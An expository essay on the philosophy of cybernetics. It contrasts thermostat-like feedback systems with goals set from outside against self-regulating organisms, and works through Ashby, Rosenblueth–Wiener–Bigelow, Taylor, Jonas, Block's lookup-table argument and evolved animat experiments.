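# Self-regulating systems and input-output systems with externally set goals

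## What are inputs, outputs, goals and rules?

In the strict sense, a self-regulating system selects or changes the standards by which it corrects itself. The usual example is a living organism. An input-output system with an externally set goal may correct itself just as well, but by a standard that a user, a designer or a signal has supplied. The usual example is a thermostat, which brings a room back towards a temperature that somebody else chose. Since the 1940s, when Norbert Wiener and others founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, engineers, biologists and philosophers have argued over whether this is a difference in kind and, if so, where in a system to look for it.

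The debate uses a small vocabulary, most of it from control engineering. Some of the disagreement depends on how people use even plain words like "system" and "rule", so the terms are worth going through carefully.

### System, state and rule

A system is the part of the world under study, and its environment is everything outside it. The entry for *system* in the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard engineering vocabulary describes the boundary between them as an imaginary surface. The position of the boundary depends on who is studying the system. *Towards a System of Systems Concepts* (Ackoff, 1971) gives the example of an architect who treats a house and its wiring, water and heating as one system, while a mechanical engineer treats the heating as the system and the house as its environment. The room temperature that switches the heating on can also be treated as part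 of the system or part of its environment. An influence can therefore be classed as external only after someone has chosen the boundary.

The state of a system is the set of values that its variables have at a given moment. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956), a psychiatrist and leading theorist of cybernetics, points out that any material object has infinitely many variables, so he defines a system as a list of variables that an investigator has chosen. He illustrates this with a pendulum 40 cm long. An experimenter pulls it 30° to one side, releases it and records its angle every quarter of a second: 30°, then 10°, then 24° on the far side. But if the experimenter releases the same pendulum from 10°, it is at 3° a quarter of a second later. The angle of 10° therefore has two different successors. If the experimenter adds the pendulum's angular velocity to the list of variables,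 each state has exactly one successor.

An input is a variable outside the system that affects what the system does next. An output is a variable that an observer reads, or through which the system acts on its surroundings. A rule is the function that gives the next state from the present state and the input. Ashby gives the example of a machine with four states, a to d, and a lever with three positions. From state a, the machine moves to c, b or d, depending on the lever's position. He insists on distinguishing the machine's movement from state to state, which happens "under its own internal drive", from a change in how it behaves, which comes from the experimenter or some other outside factor.

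Ashby describes the machine as having three rules, with the lever selecting among them. One can equally describe it as having a single larger rule that takes the lever's position as an input. Ashby used this second description in a 1961 handout, reproduced in *Machine with Input* on the online reference Principia Cybernetica Web, which says that input and internal state together determine the next internal state. The two descriptions predict the same movements, but the second is more convenient for talking about goals. Under it, moving the lever does not change the rule. The rule changes only when something alters the machine itself, as when a boy, in another of Ashby's examples, takes a toy machine apart and builds a different one from the pieces.

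Organisms have inputs too. Ashby counts every variable whose change directly affects an organism as one of its inputs, so its inputs include most of the conditions it lives in.

### Feedback in a heated room

Feedback exists between two parts when each affects the other. Åström and Murray's draft textbook (2006) defines it in much the same way as Ashby did. Ashby noticed that, by this definition, even a pendulum has feedback between its position and its momentum. Practical engineers objected to this, and Ashby thought the exact definition unimportant. Feedback *control* is narrower and needs a measured value of some variable, a reference value at which to hold it, and a correction that depends on the difference between the two values.

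A household furnace with a thermostat has all of these. In the version that opens *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter by Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini, the furnace comes on when the room falls a little below the setting and goes off when the room rises a little above it. The setting is the reference value. Heat escaping to the colder air outside is the disturbance, the influence that pushes the room away from its setting. The on-off cycling makes the arithmetic untidy, though, so suppose instead a heater whose output grows smoothly with the shortfall. For every degree by which the room temperature T falls short of the setting r, the heater adds g degrees to what the room would otherwise have. The number g is the strength of the loop. Once the room has settled, its temperature is the outside temperature plus the heater's contribution:

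T = T_out + g(r − T)

Moving the terms in T to one side gives

T = (T_out + g r) / (1 + g)

For g = 9, the table compares this thermostat with a heater that has no thermometer and always adds 15 degrees. All figures are in degrees Celsius.

| Heater | Outside | Setting | Heater adds | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 5 | 20 | 13.5 | 18.5 |
| Thermostat | −5 | 20 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Thermostat | 5 | 25 | 18 | 23 |
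| Constant heater | 5 | none | 15 | 20 |
| Constant heater | −5 | none | 15 | 10 |

When the outside temperature drops by ten degrees, the room with the thermostat cools by one degree and the other room cools by ten. When somebody turns the dial up by five degrees, the room with the thermostat warms by four and a half.

The room never quite reaches its setting, because the heater's output depends on the shortfall and the heater would stop without one. The constant heater does better in the weather it was calibrated for. A stronger loop shrinks the shortfall, as the same textbook chapter shows with a car's cruise control, where the algebra has the same form. At a reference speed of 65 mph and without feedback, a 1% slope slows the car by 5 mph. With a loop strength of 100, the slope slows it by only about 0.05 mph, but the car runs some 0.6 mph below the reference speed on level road. Real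 loops respond with delays, however, and too strong a loop can become unstable, like a public-address system that squeals when the amplifier is turned up too far.

The weather and the dial setting are both inputs from outside. With g at 9, the room temperature changes by nine tenths of any change in the setting and one tenth of any change in the outdoor temperature. In ordinary speech, the thermostat obeys the dial and resists the weather. The IEC vocabulary that defines "system" also has separate names for the two inputs. A *command variable* (2013) enters from outside "with the aim of" making the controlled variable follow it, while a *disturbance variable* (2013) is an "undesired" and mostly unpredictable input. Both definitions depend on the aims and desires of the people who use the device, so they leave open whether anything in the device itself makes one of the inputs the goal.

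The setting's place in the mechanism seems to distinguish it as the goal better than the size of its effect does. If g were 1/9, the proportions would swap, and the room's temperature would depend mostly on the weather and very little on the dial. People would then call the heater weak, not call the weather the room's goal. The IEC defines a *reference variable* (2013) as the input to a comparing element, the component that subtracts the measured temperature from the desired one. The weather affects the room by a different route.

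Ashby also concludes that if a regulator cancels every disturbance perfectly and takes its target from a separate controller, that controller has complete control of the outcome. The same holds in the formula for the room. As g grows, T approaches r, so the weather's effect shrinks toward zero and the dial setting determines the temperature almost entirely. A device's success in resisting disturbances is therefore poor evidence of its independence, since the same success gives whoever sets the target control over the outcome.

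### Four things an outsider can fix

A goal here is a state that a system brings about and restores after a disturbance. In a feedback system, the reference value specifies the goal. Calling a system "externally determined" is ambiguous because someone outside it can set at least four different things.

An outside influence can fully or only partly determine the next state of the thing it acts on. A plumber who wedges a gas valve open fixes the valve's position regardless of the thermometer reading. The weather only partly determines a heated room's next temperature, which also depends on the room's present temperature and on the heater.

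Someone outside the system can also set the reference value and let the loop make the corrections, as a householder does with a thermostat dial. The chapter by Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini describes newer thermostats with a motion detector that learn from a household's comings and goings what the temperature should be through the day. These thermostats compute the setting without anyone turning a dial, but they use a learning procedure supplied by the manufacturer and data from the household's habits.

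The rule can change while the setting stays the same. If an installer reduces the loop gain from 9 to 4, the room will be at 17 degrees instead of 18.5 for the same dial position and weather. Reversing the wiring, so that the heating increases as the room warms, would change the rule more drastically.

Finally, an outsider can be responsible for the system's existence and construction, as a factory is for a thermostat's. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, by Heylighen and Joslyn, argues that thermostats and automatic pilots are not autonomous because designers built their primary goals into them. But it also says that natural selection built the goal of survival into every living thing, so if having a built-in goal were enough to rule out autonomy, organisms would not be autonomous either. Heylighen and Joslyn also distinguish artificial systems by their function, which is to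 produce something other than themselves. Theorists who develop that idea require operational closure, in which every process in a system depends on at least one other process of the same system.

Some of a system's inputs, outputs, goals and rules can be set from outside while others are set from within. People don't choose to be born or choose the body they are born with, for example, but they do set themselves goals. Whether something counts as external also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. A householder turning a thermostat's dial is an outside influence if the system is the thermostat alone, but if the system includes the householder, the same movement is the system changing its own reference value. Anyone who holds that organisms set their own goals therefore needs to explain why they draw the boundary where they do.

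### Two senses of "self-regulating"

A thermostat is self-regulating in the sense engineers commonly use. The IEC's note to *closed-loop control* (2013) explains that the controlled variable "influences itself" around the loop. The room's temperature affects the heater, which in turn affects the room's temperature. The heater that always adds 15 degrees is not self-regulating in this sense. "Feedback control" is a good name for this weak sense, which leaves "self-regulation" for the strict one, where the system itself selects or changes the reference values or rules by which it corrects itself. An ordinary thermostat is self-regulating only in the weak sense, because its goal is set externally.

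Ackoff drew a similar distinction with more categories. A thermostat is only "state-maintaining", since it reacts in one way to each event. An electronic rat that tries different turns until it gets out of a maze is "goal-seeking", since it can reach the same end by different means. A computer that can play both tic-tac-toe and checkers is "purposive", since its goals share the aim of winning, but an outside instruction usually decides which game it plays. Only a "purposeful" system can change its goals under constant conditions, and Ackoff's most familiar examples are human beings. Without the requirement of constant conditions, any thermostat with a dial would count as changing its goals. Systems engineers still use the scheme. *Concepts of Systems Thinking*, in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, classes most machines and software as purposive, and humans and "sufficiently complex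 machines" as purposeful.

Ackoff's definition is probably compatible with Ashby's pendulum example, though the two seem to conflict. Ackoff allows a purposeful system to produce different outcomes in the same state. When one state is followed by different states on different occasions, Ashby takes this as a sign that a variable is missing from the list. On Ashby's method, if a woman changes her mind in an unchanging room, something about her must have changed that the observer did not record. But Ackoff's "state" covers only the properties relevant to a given inquiry, so other properties can change while the state stays the same. If the two positions are compatible, a system can be deterministic and still self-regulating in the strict sense. It could be enough that the variables that select its goal lie inside its boundary.

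A self-regulating system can also have inputs and outputs. An observer can describe anything that affects its surroundings and is affected by them, including an organism, in terms of inputs and outputs. Mesarovic (1967), in *General Systems Theory and Its Mathematical Foundation*, defines a system very generally, as a relation between sets, and offers two ways of specifying one. The "terminal" approach sorts the sets into inputs and outputs and looks for a procedure that leads from inputs to outputs. The "goal-seeking" approach specifies a goal and describes the system's behaviour in terms of that goal. Mesarovic regards the choice as technical, because a description in terms of a goal sometimes yields predictions where nobody has a workable formula from input to output.

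A thermostat must therefore differ from an organism in its internal organisation and in where its goals come from, since its inputs do not set it apart. This assumes that having a purpose involves more than a pattern of inputs and outputs. The definition of purpose that Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow published in 1943 casts doubt on that assumption.

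## Can purpose be defined by inputs and outputs alone?

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed that an observer can classify the behaviour of anything, and recognise some of it as purposeful, by looking only at inputs and outputs. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The paper is the classic source for the behaviourist reading, the view that the relation between a system's inputs and outputs fully describes its purposes.

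### The definitions of 1943

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines an object's output as any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input as any outside event that modifies it. A behaviouristic study examines the output and how it relates to the input. A functional study examines the object's structure and internal organisation, and treats its relations with the surroundings as incidental. The behaviouristic method deliberately leaves out structure, which distinguishes it from the functional method.

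Rosenblueth and colleagues defined behaviour as any change in an object with respect to its surroundings. Almost everything behaves in this sense, so they narrowed the class with four successive divisions, each picking out a group for the next to divide.

| Division | What qualifies | An example | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The object supplies the energy of its output | A homing torpedo | A thrown object, a soaring bird |
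| Purposeful | An observer may interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal | A person lifting a glass to drink | A clock |
| Feedback | Signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is under way | A machine that steers by the light of a moving target | A frog's strike at a fly |
| Predictive | The object responds to where the goal is going to be | A cat heading off a mouse | An amoeba following a source |

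The definition of purpose is in the second division. A goal is a "final condition" in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. For a target-seeking torpedo, the final condition is presumably contact with a ship.

Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected the idea that all machines are purposeful, and gave examples that their definition excludes. Makers design a roulette wheel specifically to behave without purpose. A clock's designer has a purpose, and the clock runs in an orderly way, but its hands do not move toward any particular final position. People can use a gun for a definite purpose, but they can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of the gun's own performance. By contrast, they called the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful".

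The third division depends on what Rosenblueth and colleagues mean by feedback. In an amplifier with positive feedback, part of the output returns and adds to the input. Negative feedback corrects errors, as a thermostat does, by using signals from the goal to restrain movements that would otherwise go past it. Philosophers had traditionally used the word "teleological" for explanation by ends, but Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve it for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

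In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow leave the boundary of purposeful behaviour unclear. They say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet they also recognise purposeful behaviour without it, such as a frog's strike at a fly, which is probably over before a signal from the frog's eyes could correct the movement. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that the two statements use "feedback" differently, since a signal from the goal only starts a quick movement but such signals guide a slower one throughout. This explanation fits the frog better than it fits another of their examples, a machine that somebody has set to hit a luminous object although it cannot detect light. It is hard to see how that machine differs from an aimed gun, which they do not count as purposeful.

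Feedback can also increase an error instead of reducing it. Suppose a light-seeking machine points 8 degrees to the right of its target and turns back by half the error it detects. The error shrinks to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. If the machine instead turns back by two and a half times the error, it swings to 12 degrees on the left, then 18 on the right, then 27 on the left, and it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that fails in this way and compare it with a patient who has a diseased cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. At rest the patient has no obvious disorder. But when the patient lifts a glass of water from a table to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills.

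Nahas quotes Wiener's recollection of how the comparison arose. Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made people overshoot when they tried to pick up something like a pencil, and Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor, which doctors often associated with injury to the cerebellum. The paper suggests that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The resemblance, found by setting aside what nerves and machines are made of, doesn't prove this on its own, but it gave physiologists something specific to test.

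The last division, prediction, comes in degrees. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, so it has to extrapolate one path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee two paths, the target's and the stone's. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because on this account it can learn only distance from smell. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought part of the difference between humans and other mammals might lie in the order of prediction that each nervous system can manage.

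### What the definition gains and what it leaves out

The definition made purpose acceptable to scientists by removing an old difficulty about time. If a torpedo turns left in order to hit a ship, the collision seems to explain the turn, even though it comes later and may never happen. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought scientists had discredited teleology chiefly because its definition implied a cause that comes after its effect. With feedback, the torpedo turns left because of the signal reaching it now, so nothing in the future has to act on the present. Similarly, a cat heading off a mouse predicts the mouse's path from its movements so far, and runs to the wrong place if the mouse dodges. A teleological system can therefore be as deterministic as any other.

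They also made a stronger claim, that purposefulness is "quite independent of causality". Nahas finds this odd and thinks it most likely means that causes belong to functional study and purposes to behaviouristic study, so a purpose is not the kind of thing that could act backwards in time. The stronger claim is not necessary to show that purposeful behaviour involves no backwards causation, because signal, turn, new position and new signal form an ordinary causal sequence in which each step follows the one that produces it.

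A second advantage is that one scheme covers machines and organisms, because the broad classes of behaviour are the same in both. Rosenblueth and colleagues acknowledged that the two differ inside. A television receiver of their day built up a picture point by point with what amounted to a single receptor, while a human eye uses some 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods at once. Such differences are a matter for functional study. They left open whether scientists should always study machines and organisms in the same way. That might depend, they wrote, on whether one group turned out to have a qualitatively unique characteristic, and none had appeared so far.

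The power to set one's own goals may be such a characteristic, but the 1943 definition leaves it out. Rosenblueth and colleagues define a goal as a relation between the behaving object and something else, such as the relation between a torpedo and a ship. This description omits whoever launched the torpedo and whoever decided that it should seek ships. The word "intrinsically" can obscure the omission. Rosenblueth and colleagues use it to distinguish the torpedo, whose own movements are directed at an end, from the gun, whose movements are not. In the older philosophical usage that Nahas traces to Aristotle and Kant, a thing's purpose is intrinsic if it arises from the thing's own activity and extrinsic if a maker or user bestows it. The torpedo's purpose is extrinsic in this older sense, even though it is intrinsic in the sense Rosenblueth and colleagues use.

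Watching an ordinary thermostat's inputs and outputs for longer can partly reveal where its goal comes from, since the room's temperature follows the dial. But a sealed thermostat might have no dial and keep a room near 20 degrees. The manufacturer may have chosen that temperature, or an accident in assembly may have fixed it. The device responds to the weather in the same way in both cases, so no record of its present behaviour shows whether anybody chose the goal.

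### Is the purpose in the behaviour or in the observer?

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) is inconsistent about how real purposes are. It defines behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, which seems to leave the matter to the interpreter. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that this wording is vague, but defended the concept by appealing to voluntary action, whose purpose they called "a physiological fact" rather than a matter of arbitrary interpretation.

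"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues for this with the example of drinking a glass of water. A person who decides to drink selects that purpose, and the movement follows automatically, without the person commanding particular muscles to contract to a certain degree and in a certain order. The paper also uses this idea to explain why physiologists had made so little progress with voluntary movement. An experimenter who stimulates the motor area of the brain activates the pathways to the muscles but does not activate a purpose.

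This account of voluntary action may be true, but it is not behaviouristic. It relies on what a person selects and where in the nervous system the selection takes effect, which are internal facts that the method had set aside. One could reply that people only get the concept of purpose from voluntary action, and that it then applies to whatever looks similar from outside. This would explain "may be interpreted", but it would not support calling a torpedo intrinsically purposeful, since nobody has any experience of being a torpedo. Rosenblueth and colleagues concluded that their definition was "operationally largely meaningless", meaning that it supplied no definite test, but kept the concept because it was useful.

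Psychologists had faced the same problem twenty years earlier. Nahas describes a group of American philosophers and psychologists, among them Edwin Holt, Ralph Barton Perry and Edward Tolman, who wanted to study purpose as a feature of behaviour rather than as something private to the mind. Tolman at first held that one can identify purpose directly in what an animal does. His student Zing-Yang Kuo accused him of inferring it instead, and Tolman soon conceded the point, but insisted that an inferred purpose is still objective. That is a reasonable position, and Rosenblueth and colleagues could have taken it too. But if purpose is inferred from inputs and outputs, they are only evidence for it and do not define it.

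### Taylor's objections and the reply of 1950

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) attacks nearly every part of the scheme in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. He observes that a still object counts as behaving if the things around it move, and that Rosenblueth and colleagues never define "correlation", on which their account of a goal depends. Neither point defeats the scheme, because a still object produces no output of its own, so the first division already excludes it from the active class, and the ordinary meaning of "correlation" is enough for most of their examples.

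His counterexamples, which Nahas recounts, are stronger objections. If a clock breaks down and happens to stop at midnight on New Year's Day, it has reached a final condition that is definitely correlated in time with another event, so it seems to have become purposeful by breaking. Similarly, a roulette wheel with a weight fixed to it tends to come to rest in one position, so it too seems to have acquired a purpose.

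In other cases, an observer cannot find the goal anywhere in the surroundings. King Arthur's knights searched for the Holy Grail, which does not exist, so they could never have reached any correlation with it. An organism develops towards an adult form that does not exist yet. Even the torpedo is a problem, since one would normally say that its aim is to destroy the ship, not the ship itself. Perry raised a similar difficulty in 1918 with the example of someone hunting for a pin. The person is not responding to any particular pin and can go on hunting even if there is no pin to find.

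A behaviourist can answer some of this by describing what *would* happen. A person is hunting for a pin if finding one would end the hunt. This still refers only to inputs and outputs, both possible and actual. The answer works less well for the knights. A convincing forgery would also end their search, so judging by their behaviour, they are searching for whatever they would take for the Grail, and that depends on what they believe. Taylor himself held that purposes involve desires and beliefs, some of which may be tacit. His view explains the knights well, but it leaves the torpedo without any purpose of its own, the conclusion that Rosenblueth and colleagues had set out to avoid.

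In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), Rosenblueth and Wiener noted that Taylor objected to almost everything in the original paper, but they defended its method. They argued that the concept of purpose is useful to science only if one can recognise purpose "from the nature of the act", without studying or speculating about the structure of the thing that acts. One of their examples was a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human driver or mechanical sensors and controls steered it.

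A man chased by a car has to predict the same swerves whether a human driver or a homing device is steering, and he can see that the car is after him without knowing which it is. People also recognise one another's purposes largely by watching, so a rule against inferring purpose from behaviour would be impractical. But the two cases look alike because the example covers only one stretch of road. A human driver might recognise the man as a friend and brake, or lose interest and go home. A simple homing device would do neither unless its builder had provided for it. The two cars pursue the goal in the same way but may differ in what could make them give it up. Some of that difference would show in their behaviour if an observer watched for long enough and in enough different situations. Watching the chase would not show who gave the car its goal.

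Rosenblueth and Wiener made a concession about the roulette wheel, or perhaps simply accepted the consequence of their view. Nahas reports that they revised their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, with the weighted roulette and the compass needle as examples. In 1943 only an object that supplied its own energy could be purposeful, but the revision also allowed for a needle that magnetism pulls into line.

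### Death, equilibrium and the "final condition"

A compass needle stops where the forces on it balance, as many other things do. In 1953, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas made such cases central to a critique of cybernetics. "Final" can mean merely last, or it can mean that for the sake of which something happens. The 1943 definition covers only the first meaning, but purpose requires the second. If a goal is just the condition in which a process ends, then death is the goal of every organism, and maximum entropy, the state in which nothing further changes of its own accord, is the goal of any isolated physical system.

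Rosenblueth and colleagues had a possible defence in their narrower notion of teleology, which requires negative feedback. This requirement gives a fairly good reason not to count death as an animal's goal. An animal far from death doesn't head for it any faster than one close to it, and a sick dog cured by a vet doesn't fall ill again to compensate. The animal repeatedly corrects its temperature, its hunger and its distance from danger, but not its distance from death.

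Equilibrium is harder to exclude. In 1943 they described teleological behaviour as behaviour that the error controls, and the error as the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". Take a room with its heating off. It cools at a rate proportional to the gap between its temperature T and the temperature outside:

rate of change of T = k(T_out − T)

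Here k is a positive number that depends on the walls and the size of the room. Now switch on the smooth thermostat of the earlier example, with loop strength g and setting r. The heater's contribution enters the same equation, which one can then rearrange:

rate of change of T = k(T_out + g(r − T) − T) = k(1 + g)(T_final − T)

T_final is the temperature at which the heated room settles. With g = 9, the heated room approaches its final temperature ten times as fast as the unheated room does, and the two final temperatures differ. But in both rooms, the temperature changes at a rate proportional to its distance from its final value. Under the 1943 wording, both rooms therefore seem to be controlled by an error.

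The unheated room could be excluded as passive, since it merely loses heat to the air outside, but this would not exclude a charged capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. When connected to a wire, the capacitor is active because it warms the wire with energy from its own store. Its charge falls at a rate proportional to how far it is from empty, and if somebody adds charge, it runs down again. It therefore meets the wording of the definition, and its "purpose" would be to become empty, which is close to what Jonas had in mind with maximum entropy.

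The natural reply is that the capacitor has no feedback in the engineer's sense. Nothing in it measures the charge and compares it with a reference value, whereas a thermostat does this with temperature. This answers Jonas on equilibrium, but not his separate complaint that cyberneticians confused serving a purpose with having one, since a thermostat compares temperatures equally well whoever chose the setting.

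The reply also creates a problem for the behaviourist reading. An observer might establish from outside that the torpedo uses feedback, by blocking the sound of the ship and seeing whether the torpedo loses its way. "Signals from the goal" has a plain meaning in this case, because the goal is a ship that gives off sound. A thermostat's goal is a temperature, which gives off no signals, and the device compares the actual temperature with that goal internally. Whether a system makes such a comparison is a fact about its internal organisation, which the behaviouristic method leaves out. Anyone who relies on feedback to distinguish goals from mere end states must therefore either look inside the system or find an external test that only a system making such a comparison could pass.

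## Can two systems that respond alike be organised differently?

In 1969 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask pointed out that experiments on a black box, a system that an observer studies only through its inputs and outputs, can show only that it behaves as though it had a goal. An experimenter can chill a room and see it return to 20 degrees without learning what happens inside the thermostat. If two systems can be organised differently inside and still give the same outputs for the same inputs, the 1943 definition of purpose cannot distinguish them. Anyone who thinks self-regulation depends on internal organisation then needs evidence beyond inputs and outputs.

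### A latch and a circuit without a loop

A latch is a circuit that switches on and stays on. An alarm that keeps ringing after the smoke has cleared contains one. Write 1 for on and 0 for off, and let x(t) be the input and y(t) the output at step t. The latch follows the rule

y(t) = x(t) OR y(t − 1)

where y(0) = 0, and OR gives 1 if at least one of the values is 1. The output at each step goes back into the gate at the next step, so the circuit contains a loop.

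Another circuit does a similar job without feedback. The incoming signal passes through two one-step delays, and a single gate receives the present input together with the previous two. The gate outputs 1 if any of the three is 1. At the third step, both this circuit and the latch output x1 OR x2 OR x3. The table shows both outputs when smoke appears only at the first step.

| Step | Input | Latch | Circuit with two delays |
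|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two circuits respond alike to all eight possible input sequences over three steps. By the fourth step, a smoke signal from the first step is no longer in the delay line. To match the latch for four steps, the delay-line circuit needs a third delay and a fourth wire into the gate. At ten steps a second, it would need 863,999 delays to match the latch for a day, while the latch would stay the same size.

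The same construction works for neural networks. In a recurrent network, some signals return to parts they have already passed through, while in a feedforward network they only move onward. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) explains how to "unroll" any recurrent network that runs for a finite time into an equivalent feedforward one by making a new copy of its parts for each step.

An observer can distinguish the latch from any particular delay circuit by waiting until the delays run out. But an observer of a sealed box does not know how many delays it might contain, so no finite record of inputs and outputs proves that there is a loop inside.

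### Replacing the mechanism with a table

A more drastic substitute is a list of what to do in every case. Suppose a system receives either 0 or 1 at each step and runs for 20 steps, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible input sequences. The list would give the system's 20 outputs for each sequence. At each step, a machine with this list finds an entry that begins with the inputs it has received so far and produces the next output in that entry. This works for any deterministic system with two possible inputs, but every extra step doubles the number of entries.

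A table for a simple thermostat is much smaller, because the thermostat needs no memory of earlier temperatures. Two sealed thermostats could both read the temperature in whole degrees from 0 to 30. One stores the number 20, subtracts the reading from it, and switches the heater on if the result is positive. The other stores 31 entries, with "on" beside every reading from 0 to 19 and "off" beside the rest. They heat a room identically while both work, although the second never subtracts one temperature from another. So no external test can pick out only the systems that make this comparison, and a behaviourist needed such a test to separate goals from mere end states.

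The device does not compare readings with 20 while it runs. Whoever wrote the table had to compare each reading with 20, but did so at the factory, before the device was switched on.

### Block's argument about intelligence

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used an enormous table to argue against behaviourism about intelligence. He first made the behaviourist view as strong as possible by defining intelligence as the *capacity* to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. A paralysed person has that capacity without being able to use it, and a clever person who pretends to be stupid has it too, so neither is a counterexample.

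Block then described a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a list. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A large team goes through them all and keeps those in which one party's remarks make sense, perhaps by imagining what a particular person would say. When a judge types a remark, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. After the judge's second remark, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far. The machine can talk sensibly for an hour about anything, so the behaviourist has to call it intelligent. According to Block, it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because somebody on the team thought of anything clever it says, such as a good pun.

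Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. Psychologism rules out only certain kinds of processing, so Block would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. In another of his examples, a man plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's play looks brilliant on both boards, but it is no evidence of his own intelligence.

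Block says the talking machine is unintelligent because its processing is so simple, not because its replies, like the chess player's moves, are borrowed. It would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no team behind it. Similarly, the thermostat with 31 entries would not compare temperatures even if nobody had written its table. Knowing where a system's abilities or goals came from therefore does not settle how it works, or vice versa.

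*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, explains why it is unintelligent. This would rescue behaviourism if the machine's conversation did differ from an intelligent person's. One obvious difference is that a list written last year contains nothing about this morning's news. Block had already answered that the team could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who knows nothing of the past 25 years but is still intelligent. A behaviourist would need a difference that missing information does not explain.

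The size of the list is a more serious difficulty. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and arbitrarily assumes that 10^15 of them make sense. A test of 100 such sentences then allows 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that behaviourists are offering a definition of intelligence, and that a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

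The philosopher Daniel Dennett pressed a better version of the objection. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had held that the task of intelligence is to prevent the exponential growth of search, so perhaps intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without such growth. Block thought this gave up the behaviourist position, since it adds a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thought the condition was ambiguous. A more efficient version of his machine might meet it if a system only has to postpone exponential growth, but human beings might not meet it if a system has to avoid that growth altogether.

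Block seems to be right about the definition, but practical limits on size make behaviour much better evidence of organisation than his example suggests. A skull has no room for a list of 10^1500 entries, so a person who talks sensibly for an hour is not using one. A box with only a few dozen simple parts that behaves like a latch all day almost certainly contains a loop. These inferences depend on how much could fit inside as well as on behaviour, and they rule out only wasteful designs. If a task is easy enough, two economical systems can succeed at it with different wiring.

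### Two simulated agents with perfect scores

*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes such a pair, produced by simulated evolution. Larissa Albantakis, a consciousness researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, placed simple agents in a digital world of 16 by 36 units. Blocks fall one at a time, moving left or right, and an agent can move one unit sideways at each step. Its task is to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its sensors register only whether a block is overhead, so it needs some memory of earlier readings. A network of on-off elements controls it, with at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements.

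Fifty separate populations of agents started with no connections and went through 60,000 generations of random mutation and selection. In 13 of the 50, agents evolved that correctly caught or avoided every block. Six of those 13 had recurrent connections, so perfect scores were possible with or without them. Albantakis compares an agent whose signals run only forward with another in which two hidden elements also send signals to each other.

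Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, treats these agents very differently. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), measures roughly how much more a system's parts constrain one another's past and future states than they would if the system were divided. To find these constraints, the method considers every possible state of the network, including those that don't arise in normal operation. A network of eight on-off elements has at most 256 states.

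The agent without loops always has some part that the rest does not affect, so its Φ is zero. The other agent's network is not integrated as a whole either, because its sensors receive signals only from the world and its motors send none back to the network. But its two linked hidden elements constrain each other, and Φ for that pair is greater than zero. Albantakis calls the pair a causally autonomous entity with its own borders. The feedforward network is only a chain of switches, and an observer can draw a border anywhere in it.

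Integrated information theory draws a system's boundary around the set of elements whose Φ is higher than that of any overlapping set, rather than letting the investigator choose it. One can accept this way of finding tightly connected groups without accepting that the groups are conscious.

The two agents match each other less closely than the latch and the delay circuit do. Both have perfect scores, but the successful populations used a variety of strategies, so the two may move differently and still reach the same result. The loop also doesn't give the agent that has it a goal of its own. Albantakis chose which blocks counted as food and which as danger, and selection shaped both networks to that rule. She acknowledges in her essay that agents like these are far from having intrinsic goals.

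Loops became more common when the task got harder. The same type of agent evolved more integrated networks in a version that took more memory, where agents had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5. Albantakis accepts that a feedforward network could do any such task if it had enough elements and enough time. A loop has the advantage when elements are scarce because it needs fewer of them, as in the latch.

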